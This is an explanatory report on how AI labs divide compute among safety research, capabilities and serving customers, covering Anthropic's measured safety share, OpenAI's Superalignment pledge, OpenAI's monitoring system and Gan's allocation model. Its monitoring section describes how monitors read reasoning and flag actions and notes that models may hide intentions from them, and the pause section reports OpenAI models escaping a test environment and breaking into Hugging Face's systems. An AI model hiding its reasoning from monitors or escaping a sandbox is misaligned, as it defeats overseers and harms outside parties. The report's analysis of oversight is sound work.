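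OpenAI spent more on research compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though research's share of the total fell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Research's half of the 2025 total was about $8 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its compute the year before. Spending on inference grew faster, by a factor of at least 2.4, because inference had received less than half of the 2024 total.

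Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's split from financial figures that the news site The Information reported in December 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on training its models, and Epoch AI counts all of this as research compute. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion at a margin of 40 percent, so serving customers cost the other 60 percent, or $2.7 billion. Research therefore took $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion total, or 60 percent.

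Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, but moderate errors in the accounts would not change the result much. Research took 57 percent of compute spending if the true margin was 30 percent, and 65 percent if it was 50 percent. Some of the $2.7 billion may also have gone to things other than chips. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from Claude. If the $2.7 billion includes that money, the research share rises to 64 percent.

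Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, so their figures are more reliable than the American estimates. The table shows both.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
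| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The companies with the least revenue had few customers to serve and put the largest share of their compute into research. OpenAI's research share fell as its business grew.

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not directly comparable, because cloud companies also run both labs' models for their own customers, and only Anthropic's total includes the chips used for this. Anthropic pays for those chips, which make up roughly 10 percent of its compute. OpenAI did not pay for the ones Microsoft used, and Epoch AI thinks that including them might have added up to 25 percent to its total. With such chips included for both labs, research took 60 percent of compute at Anthropic and perhaps only 40 percent at OpenAI. Without them, the shares are 67 and 50 percent.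 Excluding them seems better for judging what a lab could do differently, since it may be unable to move a partner's chips to research.

These are all shares of spending, which match shares of chip-hours only if the chips for research and the chips for customers cost the same. Prices seem to vary. Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic's data centre capacity at the end of the year was about three quarters of its own. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the difference. OpenAI may also be wrong about its competitor's capacity.

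The 2025 split may also be out of date. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. At the old margin of 40 percent, serving customers would have cost about $10 billion and left nothing for research, so the margin must have risen substantially. By the method used for 2025, research took half the spending if the margin was 70 percent, 66 percent if it was 80 percent, and 75 percent if it was 85 percent. A research share anywhere between half and three quarters is plausible.

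### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Other research and development used about 16 times as much.

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published it on 17 September, days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

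A lab's total compute is verifiable because chips draw power and appear on invoices. The safety share depends on how someone sorts the jobs, which is difficult when projects serve both safety and capabilities. Suppose 6 percent of research compute goes to work that is plainly about safety and another 5 percent to projects that improve both. The safety share is 6 percent if all the mixed projects count as capabilities and 11 percent if they all count as safety, so two labs with identical research could publish figures that differ by a factor of almost two.

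One week is also weak evidence because research compute is used in large blocks. Suppose a lab has 100 research chips, of which safety uses 6 and a single training run uses 40. When the run ends, its chips may sit idle for days while engineers prepare the next one. If idle chips don't count, safety's share that week rises from 6 percent to 10 percent (6 of 60), though the safety team has gained no chips. A burst of safety testing before a release would also raise the share. An average over several months would smooth out both effects, and a series of such averages would show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

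Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In AI-led work, the model makes most of the decisions under human supervision. Such a large shift toward AI-led work could change how many chips each kind of research uses, so the July figure may be out of date by the following winter.

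No outsider had checked the figure when it appeared. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. It also expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together.

### Whether a small share means too little

Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute that goes to safety does not fully measure a lab's safety effort. Anthropic makes this point itself, IT之家 reports. The $18,000 experiment of April 2026 would be a tiny part of a frontier lab's spending, though checking its result on production models would take more compute. A small share could mean that safety researchers have all the compute they can use, or that they have too little to run some of the experiments they want.

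Compute per researcher gives a rough comparison of safety and capabilities work. The 2025 count of safety researchers included 40 at Anthropic, which then had about 2,300 employees. If a fifth of the employees did research, safety researchers were about 9 percent of the research staff. With 6 percent of the compute, each would have had about two thirds as much as a capabilities researcher. If the count missed half the safety team, as some commenters suspected, each would have had less than a third as much.

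These numbers come from different years, and the fifth is only an illustration, so we can't conclude from them that safety teams were short of chips. Waiting times would be better evidence. If safety jobs wait in the queue much longer than capabilities jobs of the same size, or if managers turn down more of them, the safety team could make use of a larger share. If chips reserved for safety often sit idle, more chips would add little and the lab should hire people instead.

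### Six percent of research and 4 percent of everything

To convert Anthropic's figure into a share of all its compute, multiply it by the share that goes to research:

safety share of all compute = safety share of research compute × research share of all compute

| Research share of all compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 60% (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 3.6% |
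| 75% | 4.5% |

Safety research therefore took roughly 4 percent of total compute. The conversion assumes that Anthropic and Epoch AI define research compute the same way, which they may not. For example, when an Anthropic engineer uses Claude to write code, the chips are doing inference for a research purpose, and the cost could be recorded as either inference or research.

Gan's model was somewhat generous by comparison, since its starting split gives safety about half as much again of research compute as Anthropic measured.

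Safety's share of research compute is a better measure of the balance between safety and capabilities than its share of all compute, which also depends on how many customers the lab has. Suppose a lab consistently devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety, but strong product sales reduce research from 75 to 50 percent of all compute. Safety's share of all compute falls from 4.5 to 3 percent, even though safety still gets 6 chip-hours for every 94 that go to other research. The share of all compute is more useful for judging how much a lab could add to safety, because the lab could also reassign chips that serve customers.

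Safety compute is large in absolute terms. If July's share held throughout the third quarter of 2026, safety received between 3 and 4.5 percent of nearly $10 billion, or roughly $300 to $450 million. That is comparable to everything Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You's analysis, so a lab can keep safety at a constant share and still spend several times as much on it each year as the year before. Capabilities spending would rise by the same factor, leaving the ratio between the two unchanged.

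### Monitoring and other safety operations

Labs also use chips for safety operations, which keep existing systems under control by monitoring agents and blocking requests that look like misuse. A monitor lowers the hazard only while it runs, and it needs more chips as the systems it covers do more. Safety research, by contrast, produces lasting results, such as a training method that makes models more honest, and these add to the stock of safety knowledge S in Gan's formula. Monitoring can still help research indirectly by catching behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

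IT之家 reports that one Anthropic monitoring system, which checks agents' actions before they happen, examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026. It blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews completed work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Computers therefore do nearly all of the checking. The monitor has to process harmless actions too, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of the compute it uses.

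In August 2026 OpenAI announced a monitoring system that uses "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to safety research was also 20 percent, but of a different quantity. The system covers all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and all inference by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. Previously OpenAI had monitored only the runs it considered riskiest.

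The system uses a program to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and classifiers to monitor the model's internal activity. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can call in the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert within that time. The 20 percent provides only a partial safeguard, because earlier OpenAI research found that monitoring a model's reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions.

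The 20 percent figure applies only to monitored inference. In reinforcement learning, a model first generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the lab then updates the model based on the results. If the attempts take 70 percent of a run's compute, monitoring them adds 14 percent to the run's compute. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, which determines how much monitoring adds to the company's total. If monitored inference is a fraction m of the compute the lab would use without monitoring, monitoring takes 0.2m / (1 + 0.2m) of the new total.

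| Monitored inference, as a share of other compute | Monitoring's share of all compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |

If a lab monitored inference equal to about a fifth of its other compute, monitoring on OpenAI's terms would take 4 percent of the lab's compute, about the same share that safety research takes at Anthropic. Monitored inference could easily reach that level at a company where agents do much of the research.

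Combining research and operations can therefore make a lab look much more committed to safety research than it is. Suppose a lab has 100 chips, with 60 used for research, 35 for serving customers and 5 for monitoring. If 3.6 of the research chips are used for safety, the lab can truthfully report that safety gets 6 percent of research compute, 3.6 percent of all compute, or, with monitoring included, 8.6 percent of all compute. Dean and Larsen propose that labs disclose research and operations separately. In their hypothetical example, 4 percent goes to classifiers that check for misuse and another 4 percent to research with minimal effects on capabilities, so combining them would double the apparent share for research.

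Monitoring also slows capabilities research a little. If a lab has a fixed number of chips and takes the extra 20 percent for monitoring from the work it monitors, it can do only 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much of that work. At OpenAI, the extra compute comes out of internal research, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

### The pause that came with the monitoring

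OpenAI announced a more direct slowdown at the same time. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them itself to find weaknesses. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while the company ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test the safeguards.

The Next Web traces the decision to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. On 7 August, Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk, at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself. Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its safeguards were strong enough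 for it to continue without a pause.

During the two weeks, safety's share of the research compute in use was probably well above normal, because one large kind of capabilities work had stopped and staff were busy testing defences. A measurement over such a short period would therefore have been a poor guide to the rest of OpenAI's year. It is harder to tell how much safety research gained, since much of the work went into securing OpenAI's own systems.

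### Labs whose total is uncertain

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts such figures into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimates the capacity of four other labs from financial filings, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres.

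| Lab | Estimated compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because both labs share chips with the rest of a large company. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's Gemini model for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind-related work gets slightly less than half of Google's total. Meta's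 chips were split about equally in mid-2025 between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates, but the company has since moved strongly toward frontier AI.

SpaceXAI's total is easier to estimate because most of its chips were in two known data centres. It has since rented one of them to Anthropic, so even SpaceXAI does not use all the chips it owns.

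Epoch AI's figures for these three labs are totals that do not separate out safety research. Even if a lab disclosed how many chips it used for safety, it would be hard to work out the share without a firm total. If DeepMind used the equivalent of 50,000 H100s for safety research, that would be 5 percent of its compute at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 2 percent at the top.

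## Promises of compute for safety and how they were kept

The share of compute that currently goes to safety is hard to check when the total is uncertain. A promise about future shares is even harder to check, because the total may be many times larger when the promise falls due. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

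OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within those four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the system's work. It would first have to train the system, search it for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. All of these steps require compute, so funding for salaries alone would not have been enough.

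Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. "20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike wrote on Twitter, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A fifth of all compute would indeed be a lot, about five times the roughly 4 percent of total compute that safety research seems to have had at Anthropic in July 2026. But OpenAI had promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, and it left several things undefined:

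- "Secured" could mean only the chips already running, or also chips on order for later delivery.
- OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years.
- One passage announces the new team and the compute for "this effort" in the same sentence. Another says that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute."
- Nothing says which experiments count as work on aligning superintelligence.
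- OpenAI named nobody to measure the compute and set no date for reporting on it.

Readers filled these gaps differently. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years, which suggests a much larger base. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wrote that 20 percent of the company's compute resources would go to the Superalignment team and gave no date.

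### How growth dilutes the pledge

These readings differ more as OpenAI's compute grows. If one unit is the work that the July 2023 chips can do in a year, and compute triples every year, OpenAI has 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in the four years, or 40 in total. A fifth of that total is 8 units. A fifth of the original chips, used for safety in all four years, provides 0.8 units. If OpenAI owed only a fifth of one year's work, spread over four years at 5 percent a year, the amount is 0.2 units, a fortieth of the largest figure.

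For a pledge of a fraction p of the original compute each year, with total compute growing by a factor g each year,

share of the four-year total = 4p × (g − 1) / (g⁴ − 1)

| What OpenAI owes safety | Compute doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute in the four years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 compute each year | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
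| 5% of the July 2023 compute each year | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's compute roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, judging by the electrical capacity it has disclosed. A fifth of its capacity at the end of 2023 was equal to 6.7 percent of the total a year later and 2.1 percent at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the share of computing power was probably lower.

The table assumes that compute jumps once a year. If it instead grows steadily from July 2023, still tripling each year, the shares of 2.0 and 0.5 percent fall to about 1.1 and 0.3 percent. Counting chips on order would raise both shares. For example, if OpenAI had already contracted for 5 units of work over the four years, a fifth of that would be 1 unit, or 2.5 percent of the 40 units.

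Growth also makes the pledge easier to meet late. In the fourth year of the tripling example, OpenAI could supply the whole 0.2 units by using all its chips for safety work for less than three days. The 0.8 units would take eleven days. The four years end in July 2027, so if OpenAI may supply all the compute at the end, the pledge is not yet due.

A company can reasonably limit its promise to a share of the compute it already has. The 0.8 units can run the same number of experiments of a given size however many chips OpenAI adds for other purposes. But experiments on the newest models get larger as the models do, and OpenAI's plan depended on scaling up the research once the automated researcher worked. The promised chips also fall from 20 percent of all compute in the first year of the example to 0.7 percent in the fourth, which changes the balance between safety and capabilities.

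### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised compute, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

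According to these sources, the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and the amount was far below 20 percent. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

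The team still published some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike had already made part of the complaint under his own name, writing after he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. Five of Kahn's sources agreed and said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The sources also thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If so, the pledge had not reserved any chips for the team, and its share depended on who argued for it each quarter.

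The anonymous sources came from a team that had just lost its leaders, so they may have had grievances. They also had reason to stay anonymous, because departing staff had signed agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticised the company. Their accounts match one another and Leike's, which makes the general account credible. The refused requests are better evidence of a shortage than a low share of compute would be, because they show that the team had uses for more chips. However, chips were scarce for everyone, and Kahn does not report how often managers turned down other teams.

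Kahn's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not with the larger total it had later, so growth in OpenAI's compute does not explain the gap between the team's share and 20 percent. The schedule for providing the compute could explain some of it. One source said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or "1% or 2%" for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If the sources are right, the team did not get 20 percent each year, but it may have gotten 5 percent.

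The "1% or 2%" in Kahn's article is an example of a possible schedule, so it is not evidence that the team's actual share was 1 or 2 percent. Even a measured share would be hard to interpret without knowing whether it was a share of OpenAI's current compute or of its July 2023 compute. If compute was tripling yearly, OpenAI had about two and a half times as much in May 2024 as in July 2023. A team using 2 percent of the May 2024 compute would then have had the equivalent of about 5 percent of the July 2023 compute. That is a quarter of what it could expect at 20 percent a year, but all of what it could expect at 5 percent a year.

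### OpenAI's later account

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its compute to AI safety research. Their question left out the pledge's words "secured to date." OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over "a multi-year period", and was still upholding this commitment. Its letter said the compute had always been meant for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team." Altman posted the same explanation.

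The letter and Kahn's sources can both be right about the amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023, and 3 went to the Superalignment team, 10 to researchers training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, and 7 to people testing models for dangerous abilities. Safety work across the company would then have 20 chips, but the Superalignment team would have a small fraction of what its members expected.

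*Introducing Superalignment* supports half of OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was not reserved for a single team. But all of those teams were supposed to work on aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. By that description, the 10 chips for refusals should not count towards the pledge, and the 7 for testing would count only if the tests helped align much stronger systems.

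The wider definition also makes the pledge easier to meet without any change in behaviour. If OpenAI had 100 chips and already used 15 for product safety, it would need to commit only 5 more under the letter's definition, but 20 more under the original announcement's.

OpenAI's idea of useful safety work was also changing. In their reply to Leike in May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. The change moved effort away from the problem the 2023 pledge was meant to solve, though there may be good reasons for it, since researchers can learn a great deal from real models.

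In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that people close to Altman had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to run OpenAI. The investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which Farrow and Marantz described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Sutskever led the team that expected the compute, so his distrust is a reason not to rely on the company's word that it is keeping the pledge, although general allegations about Altman's honesty do not establish how many chips the team received.

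OpenAI most likely failed to give the team the compute that its members, and most readers of the announcement, thought it had promised. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the literal pledge, because the period runs until July 2027 and the wording allows many ways of counting. The letter's statement on the pledge contains no figure for the compute used so far.

### What labs have promised since

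In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses that term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

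- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

None of these terms sets a share of compute for safety research. Google, Meta and the other signatories could meet them all with a very small safety research programme. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system works as intended without asking how many chips safety researchers have.

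The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding," while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." The accord mentions possible future laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to agree on how to count safety compute.

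Anthropic went further on its own in November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out a framework for legislation and described steps the company had already taken towards it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from capabilities work, into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It planned to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities team leads.

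That promise covers people, and how much it adds to safety research depends on whether compute moves with them. Suppose Anthropic has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and safety uses 6 percent of research compute. Each safety researcher then has about two thirds as much compute as a capabilities researcher. If 150 people move from capabilities to safety and the division of compute stays the same, that falls to about a fifth.

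Under Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labour by 2.5 with unchanged compute would raise the rate of safety progress by about 66 percent. Multiplying both by 2.5 would raise it by 150 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the formula treats added labour as if the same people worked faster, and hiring more people helps less than that. Some of the staff are also moving to security, which may need few chips. But an alignment team that grows this much without more compute could face the kind of shortage Leike described.

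Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if needed. The delay applies only to pretraining, so other research can continue.

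How much the delay helps safety depends partly on how Anthropic uses the chips in the meantime. If pretraining would have used 40 percent of research compute, and all of that goes to safety for six weeks, safety's share rises from 6 to 46 percent during the delay and averages 10.6 percent over the year. If Anthropic instead uses the chips to improve existing models through reinforcement learning, safety still gets 6 percent, and capabilities research loses much less than one would expect from the delay.

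A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the pause on their later training anyway. Another replied that misusing such a public statement would be egregious enough for an employee to expose it. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers as a further sacrifice by Anthropic. The transfer makes a sham less likely, but figures for compute use before and during the delay would be more direct evidence.

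Anthropic's remaining promise on pace is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Safety and security work may continue during the wait, which Anthropic describes as experimental. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, safety researchers would have the newest one without competition from capabilities research about 15 percent of the time.

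The table compares these promises by what they measure.

| Promise | Unit of measurement | Share of compute for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | 20% |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight | None in the reported terms |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Staff moved, weeks of delay, days of waiting | None in the reported measures |

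OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring, announced in August 2026, is for the ongoing supervision of models rather than research, so it does not belong in the last column. Anthropic's 6 percent was measured over one week and set no minimum for later weeks. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining the risks of AI. That phrase could describe 6 percent of compute or 30 percent of staff time, and either figure could fall without the company breaking its word.

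### What makes a pledge checkable

A lab could instead promise to devote at least 10 percent of its research compute to safety research every quarter, and to have outside evaluators publish the result. The 10 percent figure matters less than the other terms, which OpenAI's pledge lacked.

The denominator is the research compute the lab uses in that quarter. This amount grows with the lab, so growth cannot dilute the pledge as it did OpenAI's. It excludes compute that serves customers, so a rise in sales does not change the result. If safety researchers get chips a third as powerful as everyone else's, 10 percent of chip-hours is only 3.6 percent of the processing, so the lab should convert its chips to a common standard, such as the H100 equivalents that Epoch AI uses.

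A quarter is long enough to smooth out the effect of one training run starting or ending, and short enough that a lab can't put off its whole contribution until the pledge is nearly over or the people who made it have left. Both leaders of the Superalignment team left OpenAI within the first year of its four-year pledge. Labs that already set compute budgets every quarter, as OpenAI did, could make the safety share a fixed line in the budget so that safety researchers don't have to argue for it again each time.

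Safety research has to be defined before the first measurement, and the definition has to deal with work that also improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful projects as capabilities work. That rule would suit a minimum share, since a lab could not reach 10 percent by relabelling capabilities work as safety research. The definition should also exclude monitoring, which at OpenAI's rate could by itself take up close to 10 percent of a lab's compute. A lab could still make a separate promise of money or chips for monitoring.

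To find out what compute was used for, outside evaluators need access to job records and sometimes to the people who ran the jobs. Instead of examining every job, they could draw 400 chip-hours at random from a quarter's records and classify the work done in each. If safety's true share is 10 percent, the estimate will usually fall within 3 percentage points of it, which is accurate enough to expose a lab that promised 10 percent but delivered 5. Getting within 1 percentage point would take about 3,500 draws. The evaluators should sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because a few very large jobs use much of the compute.

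Anthropic has begun to create the access this would require. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the decision in September, and Amodei wrote that the evaluators had started work by November. The evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the company's research speed to avoid helping competitors. A single percentage each quarter would reveal much less to competitors, so a lab would have little competitive reason to withhold it.

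## Where extra safety compute should come from

A lab that promises safety research a larger share of its compute has to take the extra compute from capabilities experiments or from serving customers. Gan built his model of a lab's compute mainly to compare these two sources.

### The three equations

The model covers the 18 months between two milestones that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. At the first, AI can fully automate coding, and at the second it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. The lab's stock of chips, K, starts at 1 and doubles every six months. At what Gan calls full speed, the lab keeps to its starting split throughout, with 50 percent of its chips for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. With x as the capabilities share and s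 as the safety share,

capabilities progress per month = φ(F) × √(x × K)

safety learning per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

hazard per month = (h + k × capabilities progress) × e^(−S)

The factor φ(F) represents AI's help with research, which makes capabilities progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same compute. S is all the safety learning so far. When safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute, S grows by 0.086 a month, enough to halve all later hazard every eight months. The worked examples on the ratio of rates use the same hazard equation, with state risk h and step risk k.

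Suppose the lab halves its capabilities share from 50 to 25 percent. Because of the square root, progress at any given date and capability level falls to 71 percent of its former speed. If the lab's compute never grew, the 18 months would stretch to 25.5, a delay of 7.5 months. But compute doubles every six months, so the research a lab can do in a month doubles every twelve months. If research is measured in units such that the lab can do 2^(t/12) − 1 of them by month t, the original 18 months of work comes to 1.83 units. Halving the share raises the requirement by a factor of 1.41, to 2.59 units, which the lab completes at month 22.1, a delay of only 4.1 months.

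In the second equation, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The bracket rises from 1 to 1.21, because the half of learning that needs no dedicated compute stays the same and the other half rises only with the square root of the share. Tripling the share to 15 percent would speed up learning by just 37 percent. Growth in the lab's total compute has no effect in this equation, which depends on safety's share of compute rather than its number of chips.

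### What customers and capabilities research give up

Gan measures the effect of both sources by the value of the services customers lose. The value of services rises with the square root of the compute that serves customers, adjusted for the quality of the models, so customers lose the least from the first chips a lab takes from them. In his main example, a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months and forbids any capability level from arriving more than 12 months late. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, the lab can cut their share from 45 to 35.2 percent and raise safety's from 5 to 14.8 percent. This 22 percent cut in customers' compute reduces the value they receive by 11.5 percent.

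Taking compute from capabilities research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time but prolongs exposure to state risk. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will release when the period ends.

Whether customers could use those freed chips matters a great deal. The table starts from the plan that gives safety 14.8 percent of compute and compares the two ways of moving one more percentage point into safety. Effects are scaled so that taking the point from customers equals 100.

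| Effect of one more point for safety | Taken from customers | Taken from capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of the period | none | 0.11 months |
| Reduction in hazard | 100 | 125 |
| Services lost, if customers can use all the freed chips | 100 | 168 |
| Services lost, if customers can't use a larger share than 45% | 100 | 94 |

Moving a point of compute from capabilities research to safety reduces hazard by a quarter more, because the extra learning time is worth more than five times the harm from longer exposure. But if customers could use all the freed chips, a month's delay would deprive them of a much larger supply of AI services, and that loss would exceed the value of the extra safety under a limited budget. If they couldn't use all the chips, they would lose only the improvement in quality during the delay.

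Gan calls the break-even point the funding threshold. Taking extra safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capabilities research if customers would get more than 63.5 percent of all chips after the 18-month period ends. If they would get less, capabilities research should give up some of its share instead. The 63.5 percent refers to demand for AI services after the period and is not a recommended share for safety.

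### How far the risk falls

At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The table shows how far each plan reduces it when customers lose the same 11.5 percent under every plan.

| Plan | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Constant shares, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages, taken from customers | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
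| Twelve stages, taken from customers | 50% | over a third at first, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |
| Constant shares, if customers can't use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

A constant safety share of 14.8 percent of all compute equals 23 percent of research compute, nearly four times the share Anthropic measured in its week in July. The first stage of the two-stage plan gives safety about a third of research compute. Gan cites a 2024 proposal with a similar figure, in which Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

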